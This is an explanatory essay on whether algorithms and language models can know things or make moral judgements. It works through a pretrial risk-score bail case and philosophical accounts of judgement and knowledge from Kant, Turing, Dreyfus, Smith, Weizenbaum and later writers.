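# Whether Algorithms Can Know and Make Moral Judgements, and Why It Matters Who Decides

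## Algorithms, predictions and decisions

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer carries out. Programmers may write its rules, or a computer may derive them from data. For decades people used algorithms mostly for work that nobody would call judging, such as running payrolls and sorting records. Now American courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to return for trial, and people ask chatbots moral questions. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether such systems know anything, whether their output can ever be a moral judgement, and whether something is lost when a person no longer decides. A papal encyclical of 2026 brought the dispute to a much wider public. The answers depend a good deal on the system and on how much of a decision it takes over.

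### Rules, scores and language models

In the oldest systems, a programmer writes every rule. ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and filled in a template, so it might respond to "I am unhappy" by asking how long the user had been unhappy. Tax software also follows rules that programmers write. Anyone who wants to know why such a program gave a certain output can trace it to a line that somebody wrote and ask that person what the line is for.

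The builders of a statistical model choose an outcome to predict and some facts they expect to bear on it. They collect past cases in which they know both, and a computer works out how strongly each fact is associated with the outcome. The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, which some American judges consult before trial, is a simple example. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. The finished tool is a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand. Other statistical models combine thousands of inputs in ways that nobody could work through by hand, but they also produce a number that estimates something unknown.

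A language model is a statistical model of text. To train one, developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They feed a stretch of it into a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, the training program computes a penalty of −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The program then changes all the adjustable numbers slightly to reduce the penalty and moves on to the next stretch. To produce text, the developers run the network, pick a token according to the probabilities, add it to the end of the text and repeat.

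After this first phase the model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question, so developers train it further on examples of good answers. They also have people or other models rate its answers, and adjust the network to make answers like the highly rated ones more probable. In a further phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a program can check the result automatically, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives that as a reason why recent gains have been concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers choose the data, the ratings and the tasks, but they do not write the rules the network follows, and nobody can say what most of its billions of numbers are for.

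People readily take fluent text as a sign of a mind, as some users of ELIZA already did on very little evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a system's observable performance from claims about its underlying capacities, and considers each capacity, such as knowledge, understanding or moral competence, separately.

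The limits on AI performance that people cited a year or two ago are a poor guide to late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people typically take over tasks that the model completes with 50% success. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays press figures for METR's update, which indicate that recent models finish tasks that take people about a working week and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. In mathematics, the commentator Zvi says in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann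 Hypothesis. Results are weaker where no program can check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the everyday work of the research institute Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Performance on this kind of work is still improving, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates that its agents, models that carry out multi-step work with software tools, succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March.

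### A judge with a risk score

Suppose a nineteen-year-old man has spent the night in a county jail after a fight outside a shop. He also has an open shoplifting charge, and he missed a hearing in that case last year because, he says, he was in hospital. No court has found him guilty of either offence. In the morning he comes before a judge for what American courts call a first appearance. She has to decide whether to release him until his trial and, if so, on what conditions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a consensus that courts should avoid jailing people at this point unless the risks of release are high enough. Judges ordinarily consider, among other concerns, the risk that the defendant will not come back to court and the risk that he will commit a new offence before the case ends.

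The judge has the PSA's results in front of her. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the project that supports the tool, lists the nine factors behind them: age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, and six facts about past convictions, missed hearings and sentences. The tool uses different subsets of these factors to make three predictions. The defendant gets a score from 1 to 6 for how likely he is to fail to appear, another from 1 to 6 for how likely he is to be arrested again, and a flag if his points for a new violent arrest are high. For the flag, the points table in *Simulator for Tools* gives him two points if the fight counts as a violent offence, one more because he is under 21, and one for the pending charge, for a total of four out of a possible seven.

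Along with the scores, the judge sees a recommendation, which comes from a separate set of hand-written rules. Researchers who have studied the tool call these rules the Decision-Making Framework, and APPR calls its version a Release Conditions Matrix. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the framework as a deterministic formula that combines the scores with other information, such as a jurisdiction's resources and how much misbehaviour it will tolerate. So the judge is already dealing with two kinds of system. A court could also give a language model the whole file and ask it for a recommendation with reasons. Some arguments about machine judgement don't apply to a table of points and matter only if a court uses a language model in this way.

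### The stages of the decision

Settling what happens to this man takes several steps, though an experienced judge may go through them in a few minutes.

Someone has to gather the facts about a defendant, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) records only some of them. It records whether he missed a hearing in the past two years, but not whether he was in hospital at the time. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) defines a failure to appear as a missed hearing to which the court responded with a warrant or something similar. If the court issued a warrant last year before anyone had heard about the hospital stay, the missed hearing now counts against him. His lawyer can explain this to the judge, who can decide whether to believe it, but the explanation can't be entered in the PSA.

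Predicting means using those facts to estimate what he will do. Fresno County's *Public Safety Assessment*, a leaflet for the public, gives a success rate of 89% for defendants with the lowest score for failing to appear. That is a frequency in a group, and it bears on any one defendant only so far as he resembles the others with his score. California Courts' *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* says the score represents the likelihood that a defendant will commit a new crime or miss court. By APPR's definition, however, the tool predicts a new arrest, including an arrest by citation or summons. Some people commit crimes without being arrested, and police arrest some people who have committed none, so a judge who takes the score as the likelihood of a new crime will misread it.

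Even a good estimate doesn't settle how much risk is too much. Someone has to weigh the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or hurt someone against the harm of holding a person who may be innocent in a cell for weeks, perhaps at the loss of his job. Local officials do part of this weighing long before the hearing, when they draw up the matrix. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) points out that every jurisdiction gets its PSA scores from the same algorithm, but the matrix varies. Two men with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations in different counties. Since the prediction is the same for both, the difference has to come from how much risk officials in each place were willing to accept or what they were able to pay for.

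Choosing is a further step, because the judge must pick from the options available. She might release the defendant on his promise to return, order monitoring, confine him to his home, set cash bail or keep him in jail. She may think supervised release would be best but find that the county doesn't offer it. Her choice also doesn't always settle the outcome. As *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* notes, setting cash bail does not by itself determine whether the defendant goes free. That also depends on whether he can pay.

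Last, somebody has to answer for the choice. If the defendant goes home and hurts someone, or stays in jail and turns out to be innocent, people will want to know why. They can ask the judge for her reasons, and a higher court can reject them. They can't question a table of points, but they can ask the people who built it or the county that adopted it to explain their choices. California Courts assure the public that a judge will always make the final decision. How much that assurance means depends on how the judge uses the recommendation.

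The stages can come in a different order, and different parties can carry them out. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) proposed a design in which the algorithm attaches an error rate to every prediction and hands the decision to the judge when the uncertainty is too high. *Simulator for Tools* describes a procedure in which the scores are used even earlier and influence whether the police charge a person by summons or by a warrant that a judicial officer must approve. "The algorithm decides" could describe any of these arrangements, so it is worth asking which stages the speaker means.

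### Four questions about the same system

Public argument about cases like this one tends to slide between four questions:

- Does the system itself know anything, or judge anything?
- Can people gain knowledge through it?
- Does it decide well?
- Should it decide?

Two arguments about whether algorithms should decide leave out a premise about what gives anyone the authority to do so. One is "A machine has no idea what justice is, so it has no business setting bail", which draws a conclusion about what the system may do from a claim about what it is. The other is "It predicts better than judges, so let it decide", even though prediction is only one stage of a decision. Either conclusion might be right, but the missing premise is usually the part in dispute.

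If the county has checked the scores against what later happened, and about nine in ten people with a certain score came back to court, the judge now knows something useful. This does not mean that the table of points knows it, any more than a thermometer knows that a child has a fever. The check also does not show whether the county's matrix turns the scores into sensible recommendations, because it covers only the scores.

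Suppose the language model in the other version of the case really does judge, meaning that it grasps what is at stake for the defendant and reaches a view on the merits. It may still judge badly. The judge may also be unable to tell whether to trust it, in which case she learns nothing from it even when it is right. Even good judgement would not give the model the right to decide. A retired judge watching from the public gallery may see better than the presiding judge what ought to happen to the defendant, but has no authority to decide the case.

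Experiments can help show whether a system decides well, once people have agreed on what "well" means (fewer missed hearings, fewer new arrests, fewer innocent people in jail), but the experiment has to match the question. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports a randomised trial of how the PSA affects judges' decisions. The trial had no condition in which the tool decided alone, which, according to the paper, makes the tool alone harder to evaluate. A finding that judges do better with the score would not show, without further assumptions, how well the score would do without a judge. Even if a formula did make good decisions alone, that would not show that it had judged anything, or that a defendant has no claim to a hearing before a person.

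It can make sense to let a system decide even when the answer to every other question is no. A traffic light decides who crosses first, and hardly anyone objects that it doesn't understand fairness. A county might likewise release everyone below a certain score on a minor charge without waiting for a hearing, because they would spend the days before the hearing in jail. That would be a reason to let the formula decide even if it knows nothing, the judge learns nothing from it, and it does somewhat worse than she would with an hour for each case.

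## Is judgement more than calculation?

Thomas Hobbes thought judgement was no more than calculation. In *Leviathan* (1651) he described reasoning as reckoning, the adding and subtracting of the consequences of words. Immanuel Kant gave a reason to doubt this more than a century later, and critics of artificial intelligence have since given others. The dispute is about whether following a procedure from inputs to an output could ever amount to deciding what a situation is, what matters in it and what follows, when no rule fixes the answer.

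Joseph Weizenbaum, who built ELIZA, offered a rough way to tell judgement from calculation in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He called the rules of a game complete if no two referees facing the same position could disagree about it. Their decision is then a calculation, not a judgement. The rules of chess are complete in this sense, but those of football are not, since referees argue about whether a handball was deliberate. The PSA's points table is also complete, because two careful clerks with the same entries will reach the same total, though two careful judges who see that total may still disagree about whether to release the nineteen-year-old. The test works less well for computers, because two copies of a program will agree even on a question that has no settled answer.

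### Kant's regress

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant defined judgement as the ability to tell whether something falls under a given rule. He argued that logic cannot supply rules for doing this, because they would lead to an infinite regress, as Allison (2001), in *Kant’s Theory of Taste*, explains. With two further steps, the argument becomes an argument about computers:

1. To apply a general rule, a person has to tell whether the case at hand falls under it.
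2. If a second rule tells her how to do that, she has to tell whether the second rule covers this case.
3. A third rule for applying the second leaves her in the same position, and so on without end.
4. People do apply rules, so at some point they must simply see that a case fits.
5. A computer does nothing but follow rules.
6. So a computer cannot do what people do at step 4.

Only the first four steps are Kant's. He called the ability a "peculiar talent" that people can practise but not be taught. He also restricted the point to ordinary logic, because he thought philosophy could specify in advance which instances our most basic concepts apply to.

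The bail case illustrates the regress. The defendant's violence flag depends partly on whether his current charge is violent. A county can publish a list of violent offences, and a clerk can check the charge against it. But a prosecutor first had to decide whether what happened outside the shop was an assault or a scuffle. If the list also defined "scuffle", she would still have to decide whether this incident fit the definition.

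Step 5 is the weak one, because a computer doesn't need a rule for applying its rules either. When a processor reaches an instruction to add, its circuits add without a further instruction for recognising the first. So the regress stops in machines as well as in people, and if judgement required only that, a pocket calculator would have it. Kant's argument does show that written instructions are never enough on their own. This matters a good deal for a hand-written program, because somebody usually has to turn the fight into a charge code before the program can start.

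A trained network can take over some of that work. Suppose a court collects thousands of descriptions of fights that lawyers have labelled violent or not violent, and trains a network to label new ones. The network follows rules exactly, but they are rules of arithmetic, such as "multiply these two numbers", and nobody has given it a definition of violence to apply. So the claim that a computer only follows rules is false in the sense that step 5 needs. The network acquired its ability by practice on examples, roughly as Kant described. It may label fights badly, perhaps by reacting to the word "knife" wherever it appears, but the regress gives no reason to think it must classify badly.

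Kant's later work makes the comparison less favourable to the network. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), he distinguished determinative judgement, which applies a rule one already has to a particular case, from reflective judgement, which starts with the case and has to find the rule. A judge needs reflective judgement when none of her usual categories fits, as might happen if a defendant missed his hearing because a forged notice sent him to the wrong building. A network with two labels can't do this because it can't invent a third. Allison argues that for Kant even ordinary judgements about experience include some reflection, so on this reading the network is not judging even when it labels a fight correctly. A language model can at least propose a new category and give reasons for it, but whether it is then judging depends on what else judgement requires, which the regress doesn't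 settle.

### Turing's answer about rules and laws

Alan Turing (1950), the mathematician who helped found computer science, considered a related argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. A driver's rule might be to stop at a red light and go at a green one. If a fault makes both appear together, perhaps she should stop, but that decision may cause further difficulty later. Turing agreed that it seems impossible to write rules of conduct for every eventuality, but he rejected the conclusion that people are therefore not machines.

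Turing reconstructed the argument that people cannot be machines from two premises: a person who lived by a definite set of rules of conduct would be no better than a machine, and no such set of rules exists. The conclusion doesn't follow. Even if everything that lives by such rules is a machine, there might be machines that don't, just as there are dogs that aren't spaniels.

The argument becomes valid if it replaces "rules of conduct", which a person can be aware of and act on, with "laws of behaviour", meaning laws of nature as they apply to a human body. Turing's example of such a law is that if you pinch a man he will squeak. If no such laws governed people, people would not be machines. But nobody can establish that there are no such laws, because only observation could reveal them, and no amount of failed searching would justify concluding that there are none. Turing illustrated this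 with a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, which used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict a new one. Fixed laws governed everything the program did, but an outside observer would have had little hope of finding them.

This removes an objection to machine judgement, but Turing acknowledged that it does not show that any machine judges. He compared the search for the mind to peeling an onion. We strip away each operation that we can explain mechanically, and may find nothing inside the last skin, in which case the whole mind is mechanical. He did not claim that this was a convincing argument, and called it a recitation "tending to produce belief".

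If brains are mechanisms and people judge, then some mechanisms judge, so the fact that a computer is a mechanism does not rule out machine judgement. But a mechanism may do something other than calculate. A heart pumps blood, which a computer simulation of a heart does not do. Someone who thinks judging is like pumping in this respect can accept that the brain is a mechanism and still deny that a computer judges. John Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument of this kind.

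Turing granted that the nervous system, unlike a digital computer, is not a discrete-state machine, but he replied that a digital computer could still give the right sort of answers. For example, a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, might give slightly varying values for π. A digital computer could imitate it by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. A questioner would find the two very hard to distinguish, although they work quite differently inside. Turing's reply is adequate if judgement depends on what a system can do, but not if it depends on how the system does it.

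### Dreyfus on skill

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, attacked the assumption behind the systems researchers were building, that people who behave intelligently must be following rules, even if they are unaware of them. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people acquire skills. A beginner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor has specified. An experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine, the slope and the traffic, and usually couldn't say at what speed she changed.

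According to this argument, experts start with rules but stop relying on them, because they have met so many similar situations that they can respond to each one as a whole. If an engineer asks them for their rules, they recite the ones they learned as beginners, along with exceptions that they can never finish listing. A program built from these rules will therefore lack what makes the experts good.

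The Dreyfus brothers tested part of this on Julio Kaplan, an International Master at chess. He added up numbers that he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master, and he still more than held his own. The evidence is one player in a handful of games, but it suggests that strong fast play doesn't require conscious step-by-step analysis. It can't show that nothing in Kaplan's brain was calculating, since the adding occupied only the reasoning he was aware of. In Turing's terms, Kaplan may have used no rules of conduct while his brain obeyed laws of behaviour.

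The argument held up fairly well as a forecast about programs made from experts' rules. Engineers found many such programs brittle outside the cases they had planned for. But in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with a function that engineers had largely written by hand, which is not how Dreyfus's expert plays. So even if experts cannot state their skill as rules, a program following different rules may do the job as well or better.

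Learned systems fit Dreyfus's picture of expertise better than his opponents'. A network learns from a very large number of cases and then responds to new ones without a stated rule. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart recognised this and changed their objection. In *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) they argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared people's sense of which cases are alike, and that this sense depends on human needs, emotions and something like a human body. Language models now generalise across a huge range of written tasks without any of these, apparently because people with bodies wrote the text they learned from. This is fairly strong evidence against the revised objection on subjects that writing covers well, but weaker evidence on things people seldom put into words, such as how a frightened defendant looks when he is telling the truth.

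### Smith on reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist who taught at the University of Toronto, had machine learning in mind from the start. In the talk abstract *Reckoning and Judgment*, he counts both the older AI of symbols and logic and the newer AI of neural networks as "reckoning". He thinks the newer kind is a real advance because it doesn't assume that the world comes divided into neat objects. For example, the number of islands in a bay depends on how small an outcrop one counts, and a network can register the detail without first settling the number. But he objects that neither kind of system cares whether its representations are true.

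Drossbucket's *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), a review of Smith's book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), quotes his definitions at length. Judgement, for Smith, is a kind of understanding that

- can take objects to be objects;
- knows the difference between appearance and reality;
- is "existentially committed", both to existing itself and to there being a world that holds together whatever anyone thinks of it;
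- is "beholden to objects and bound by them"; and
- defers, which means that it lets the world take precedence when the world and a representation disagree.

Smith ends the list with "and all the rest", so it isn't complete. Reckoning is behaviour that people can interpret as being about something, in a system that does not itself understand what its representations are about and cannot hold them to account. He argues that judgement requires a system to do both for itself, and that existing systems, which do neither, only reckon.

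Smith gives the example of a computer instructed to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for his own, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. Smith argues that the computer could not have grasped that anything was wrong, because it cannot distinguish a particular stick from whatever happens to fit the description "the stick in the drive".

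Checking the serial number wouldn't reliably reveal the swap, because the trickster could copy that too. The computer would only have a more detailed description of the stick. The difficulty for Smith is that a perfect copy would also fool a person. The difference between her and the computer must therefore be that she understands there was a particular stick and that she could be wrong about which one this is, even though she can't detect the swap either.

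A language model connected to software tools can explain that distinction, plan checks for a swap, and correct its records when a check fails. This looks like deference to the world. Smith could answer that the model is only rearranging text about sticks. But then it is hard to say what behaviour would count as evidence of judgement, and he needs to explain what happens inside a system that really does care how things are. Drossbucket found it hard to tell whether Smith was outlining a specific mechanism or leaving room for a future theory. Smith's conditions are clear enough to rule out a points table, but not to settle whether a language model can judge.

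Smith also uses "judgement" in its everyday sense, for what somebody lacks when they ignore consequences or fail to uphold justice and humanity. The University of Toronto iSchool, his faculty, summarises his idea of it as dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. A judge who takes bribes to jail people knows that the defendants are real and that her paperwork misdescribes them. She could meet every listed condition and still lack judgement in the everyday sense. So even if computers fail to take objects as objects, we can't infer from that whether their decisions would be humane.

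Even if Smith is right about what judgement is, that does not settle who should decide. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, accepts that Smith's conception may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but calls it highly idealised and finds its implications for the use of AI less clear than Smith suggests. An official who gets through forty bail cases in a morning may be reckoning rather than judging for most of it. If people often fall short of the standard, a computer's failure to meet it is not enough reason to prefer a person.

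Smith's argument that judgement goes beyond calculation holds up best for learned systems, because it doesn't depend on judgement lacking rules. It does depend on a claim about what particular systems can do. In the summary of an earlier talk, Smith (2017) said that we are likely to build only systems that reckon, "based on anything we currently understand". That forecast was conditional on what was understood at the time and predates today's language models, so the claim needs to be reassessed for each new kind of system.

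### Weizenbaum on what computers ought not to do

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought the question was obscene. He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and may even reach correct ones in some cases, but argued that they ought not to have the task, because they would always decide on bases that no human being should be willing to accept.

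Weizenbaum's claim is about what people ought to do. To get from "a computer could decide this case correctly" to "it should not decide it", he needs a moral premise, roughly that a person whose liberty is at stake should have the case decided by someone who shares human concerns. Neither a computer that decided bail cases more accurately than any judge nor a proof that computers can never judge would show whether that premise is true. For the same reason, his claim doesn't depend on whether programmers wrote the rules or a network learned from examples.

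Weizenbaum also argues more cautiously in the book that, since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, we ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. Readers can easily confuse this argument with the bolder one. Its conclusion depends on what computers can do, and would no longer hold if somebody built a wise one. The bolder claim would still hold, provided that its moral premise is true. The comparison with human concerns doesn't establish that premise, because a defendant might reasonably prefer an alien process that gets his case right to a human being who gets it wrong.

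### Whether computed results depend on people for their meaning

*Algorithms Don't Have A Future* (2024), a paper in *Philosophy and Technology*, argues that calculation cannot replace judgement, because a computed result has no meaning or purpose until human judgement gives it one. The paper therefore rejects the assumption, shared by many critics of machine decisions, that this replacement is already happening.

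The paper argues that computation depends on human judgement both before and after it runs. Before a computer can start, somebody has to turn an open situation into definite quantities. A cook can work from a recipe that calls for a dash of salt and learn from how the cake turns out, but the programmer of a cake-baking machine has to decide how much salt to add, when and where, and the program then treats those decisions as fixed. After the computer has finished, somebody has to interpret its output as being about something. A 6 on the PSA is only a numeral until a reader connects it with a man who may not come back to court. The paper attributes the difference between judgement and calculation to time and language. People judge with a past behind them and an open future ahead, in words whose meaning can shift with the case, while a computation runs on whatever data it has. The paper therefore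 calls for builders to disclose the judgements that went into a system, so that users can take account of them.

Hand-written programs and simple scores fit this description well. Trained networks fit it too, as far as their origins go, because people chose the data and the objective. But calculation can replace one person's judgement even if it always depends on someone else's. If a county releases everyone below a certain score without a hearing, it still relies on the judgement of the officials who set the threshold, but a judge no longer considers each defendant, which is the loss most critics had in mind.

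Agents that set their own sub-goals are harder to reconcile with the thesis. Suppose a county gives a language-model agent access to its records and tells it to reduce missed hearings. The agent finds that many people who miss court have moved, decides to look for current phone numbers, drafts reminders and starts sending them. No official chose the goal of finding current phone numbers, and no one interprets the agent's intermediate results before it acts on them. Turing anticipated something like this in 1950 when he imagined a machine that acts on "imperatives", some of which a teacher supplies and some of which the machine produces itself, for instance by learning that one method is quicker than another.

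A defender of the paper can reply that the sub-goals all serve a purpose that people supplied. That is true in this example, but it isn't enough to establish the thesis. People also get their language and most of their purposes from parents and teachers, and nobody concludes that their judgements belong to their teachers. Turing made a similar point about originality when he asked who could be certain that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

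A grown child can reject what she learned, however, and the paper holds that a calculation cannot question its own basis. A points table certainly can't. But the county's agent might question the target the officials gave it. For example, it might notice that jailing every defendant until trial would nearly eliminate missed hearings, and ask the officials whether they really want that. The agent might only be repeating an objection from human writing, but a junior official might also have learned the objection from a textbook.

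## Can an algorithm know something?

Whether an algorithm can know something depends partly on what knowledge is, and philosophers disagree about that. They mostly accept that a lucky guess isn't knowledge, but they differ on what it lacks. Some say it lacks reasons, others a reliable method or an ability that deserves credit. Karl Popper thought there could be knowledge without anybody who knows it. A simple example for comparing these accounts is a language model that is asked what shape the Earth is and answers that it is round.

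The issue is only whether the model knows *that* the Earth is round. Many people know this without understanding why planets are round, and the model could too. The person who asked might learn something even if the model knows nothing.

### Justified true belief

On the traditional account, a person knows a claim if and only if the claim is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Krzanowski and Lipińska argue in *The Epistemological AI Turn* (2026) that language models meet none of these conditions.

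Their case is weakest on truth. They object that models have no direct grounding in reality and that developers train them for accurate prediction, but they also hold that a claim is true if it corresponds to the facts. On that view, "the Earth is round" is true whoever or whatever produces it, so a model that produces it meets the truth condition.

Justification is harder to assess. The model can list good reasons on request, such as photographs from orbit and Earth's curved shadow on the Moon during an eclipse. But these reasons may have played no part in producing the answer, since the model would probably have said "round" even if its training text had never mentioned eclipses. The same is true of most people, who heard the fact from a parent and learned the reasons later. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested whether models' confidence follows the evidence they receive. Models were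 confident and accurate when given correct evidence, but they responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence and became less confident when given irrelevant evidence, which should have made no difference. So the model meets the justification condition if it only has to be able to give good reasons, but the matter is undecided if its answer has to rest on them. The belief condition is also undecided, and is discussed at more length below.

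Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that meeting all three conditions is not enough for knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) retells a well-known example. John looks into a field, sees what he takes to be a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but there happens to be a sheep elsewhere in the field that he can't see. John's belief is true and he has good reason for it, but he is right only by luck.

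A model with a search tool could be in John's position. Suppose it looks up the Earth's shape in an encyclopedia that is nearly always right, but a prankster has replaced the entry with an account of an invented experiment that happens to conclude that the Earth is round. The model then gives a true answer from a respectable source, but is right by luck. A model's answer is not normally lucky in this way, because the people who wrote its training text had measured or photographed the Earth, or had learned its shape from others who had.

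### Reliable processes

Alvin Goldman proposed in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know what the process is or be able to defend it. On this view, called reliabilism, a toddler who sees a cup on the table can know that it is there. Krzanowski and Lipińska acknowledge that reliabilism allows for knowledge in animals and machines.

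How reliable the model is depends on how one describes the process that produces its answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall of facts from fields such as law and medicine, and the most accurate model answered 68% of the questions correctly. That is a poor basis for knowledge if the process is "answering difficult factual questions", but the model is almost always right if the process is "answering elementary questions about astronomy". Philosophers call this the generality problem. It applies to people too, since eyesight is reliable at arm's length but not across a dark field. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution, but the model meets the reliability condition on any sensible description of the process that produced "the Earth is round".

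Some philosophers doubt that reliability is enough. Keith Lehrer imagined a Mr Truetemp, who has accurate thoughts about the temperature because a surgeon secretly implanted a device that produces them. He doesn't know why he has these thoughts and has never checked them. Many people feel that he doesn't know the temperature, and they may feel the same about a model that has no grounds for trusting its answers. But models are no longer quite in his position, because they can often detect when they are likely to be wrong. The benchmark's main index, which runs from −100 to 100, penalises wrong answers and rewards a model for declining to answer when it is uncertain. The best score was 4.8 when Artificial Analysis introduced the index, and it is 54 on the newer version. Some of that gain may come from knowing more facts, and the two versions may not be strictly comparable.

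Goldman's account also keeps the belief condition. A thermometer is reliable, but it doesn't know the temperature, because it doesn't believe anything.

### Credit to the knower

Ernest Sosa compares a believer to an archer. An arrow may hit the target because the archer shot well, or because one gust blew it off course and another blew it back. The archer deserves credit for the hit only in the first case. Virtue accounts hold that knowledge is likewise a success that comes from the knower's own ability.

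Linda Zagzebski's version also requires a good motive. Fierro and colleagues describe her example of a judge who cares about justice and follows an impeccable procedure, but convicts the wrong man because someone has fabricated the evidence. Then somebody secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man. She did everything well, but the outcome was correct because of the swap rather than anything she did.

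The model does fairly well on Sosa's version. It answers "round" because training gave it a stable ability to answer such questions, and no luck like the gusts of wind was involved. It does worse on Zagzebski's, which requires the model to aim at truth. Developers first train a model to predict text and then to produce answers that people rate highly. Neither is the same as aiming at truth, although raters tend to prefer true answers. It is undecided whether a trained tendency to give true answers could amount to caring about truth.

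A critic might add that the credit for the model's correct answer about the Earth's shape belongs to the astronomers who established it, or to the developers. Jennifer Lackey raised a similar difficulty about people. A visitor to Chicago asks the first passer-by for directions and gets a correct answer. He now seems to know the way, but most of the credit goes to the passer-by. If knowing something requires deserving most of the credit, the visitor doesn't know the way, and a child who learned from her teacher that the Earth is round doesn't know that either. If a small share is enough, the model may have that share too.

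### Knowledge without a knower

Popper thought philosophers had paid too much attention to what goes on in people's heads. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he distinguished subjective knowledge, which is a state of somebody's mind, from objective knowledge, which consists of problems, theories and arguments. People create objective knowledge, but once they have written it down it no longer depends on anyone believing it. One of his examples is a computer that prints tables of logarithms, many of which nobody ever looks at. Popper counted each figure as objective knowledge because somebody could read and understand it.

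The model's answer passes this test easily. It is less clear whether the network contains the knowledge before anyone asks. Nobody can read "the Earth is round" off its billions of numbers, but a question is enough to get the model to state it.

This doesn't show that the model knows anything, because a printed atlas contains the same knowledge. Popper also counted false theories as objective knowledge, so an old treatise arguing that the Earth is flat contains it too. His account explains how a model can store knowledge but leaves open whether the model also knows anything.

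### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro and colleagues translated five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions testable on a language model. They first defined a model as believing a claim if it assigns the claim high confidence relative to the alternatives. A stronger form, belief⁺, also requires the model to believe everything that follows from the claim and nothing that implies the claim is false.

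They illustrated the definitions with Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, and the claim that platypuses are mammals. The model's answers were that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers together imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model did not meet the strictest definition, although it met two others.

To find out which definitions researchers accept, they surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated each definition from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). In the table, "agree" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagree" means a rating of 1 or 2.

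| A model knows a claim if | Llama-3 on the platypus | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is true and the model believes⁺ it | fails | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| it is true, the model believes it, and the model can give a rationale | passes | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| the model has it in its "knowledge bank" | no verdict | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| it is true and only truthfulness moves the model to believe it | no verdict | 62% agree | 57% agree |
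| the model probably believes⁺ it and its relevant consequences, and these are true | passes | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

The strictest definition is too demanding, because nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. If people did, anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would already believe every theorem. The platypus example is also a weaker objection than it seems. People accept generalisations like "mammals do not lay eggs" and "birds fly" while knowing of exceptions, so a zoologist might give all of the model's answers without contradicting herself.

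Some of the attributions are also doubtful. Fierro and colleagues credit the justified-true-belief definition to Robert Nozick, who is better known for replacing justification with a requirement that a belief track the truth. They take the "knowledge bank" definition from Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge can't be broken down into simpler parts, but a bank of stored claims is very different from that view. Most philosophers in the survey rejected the knowledge bank definition, but this is little evidence of what they think of Williamson's view.

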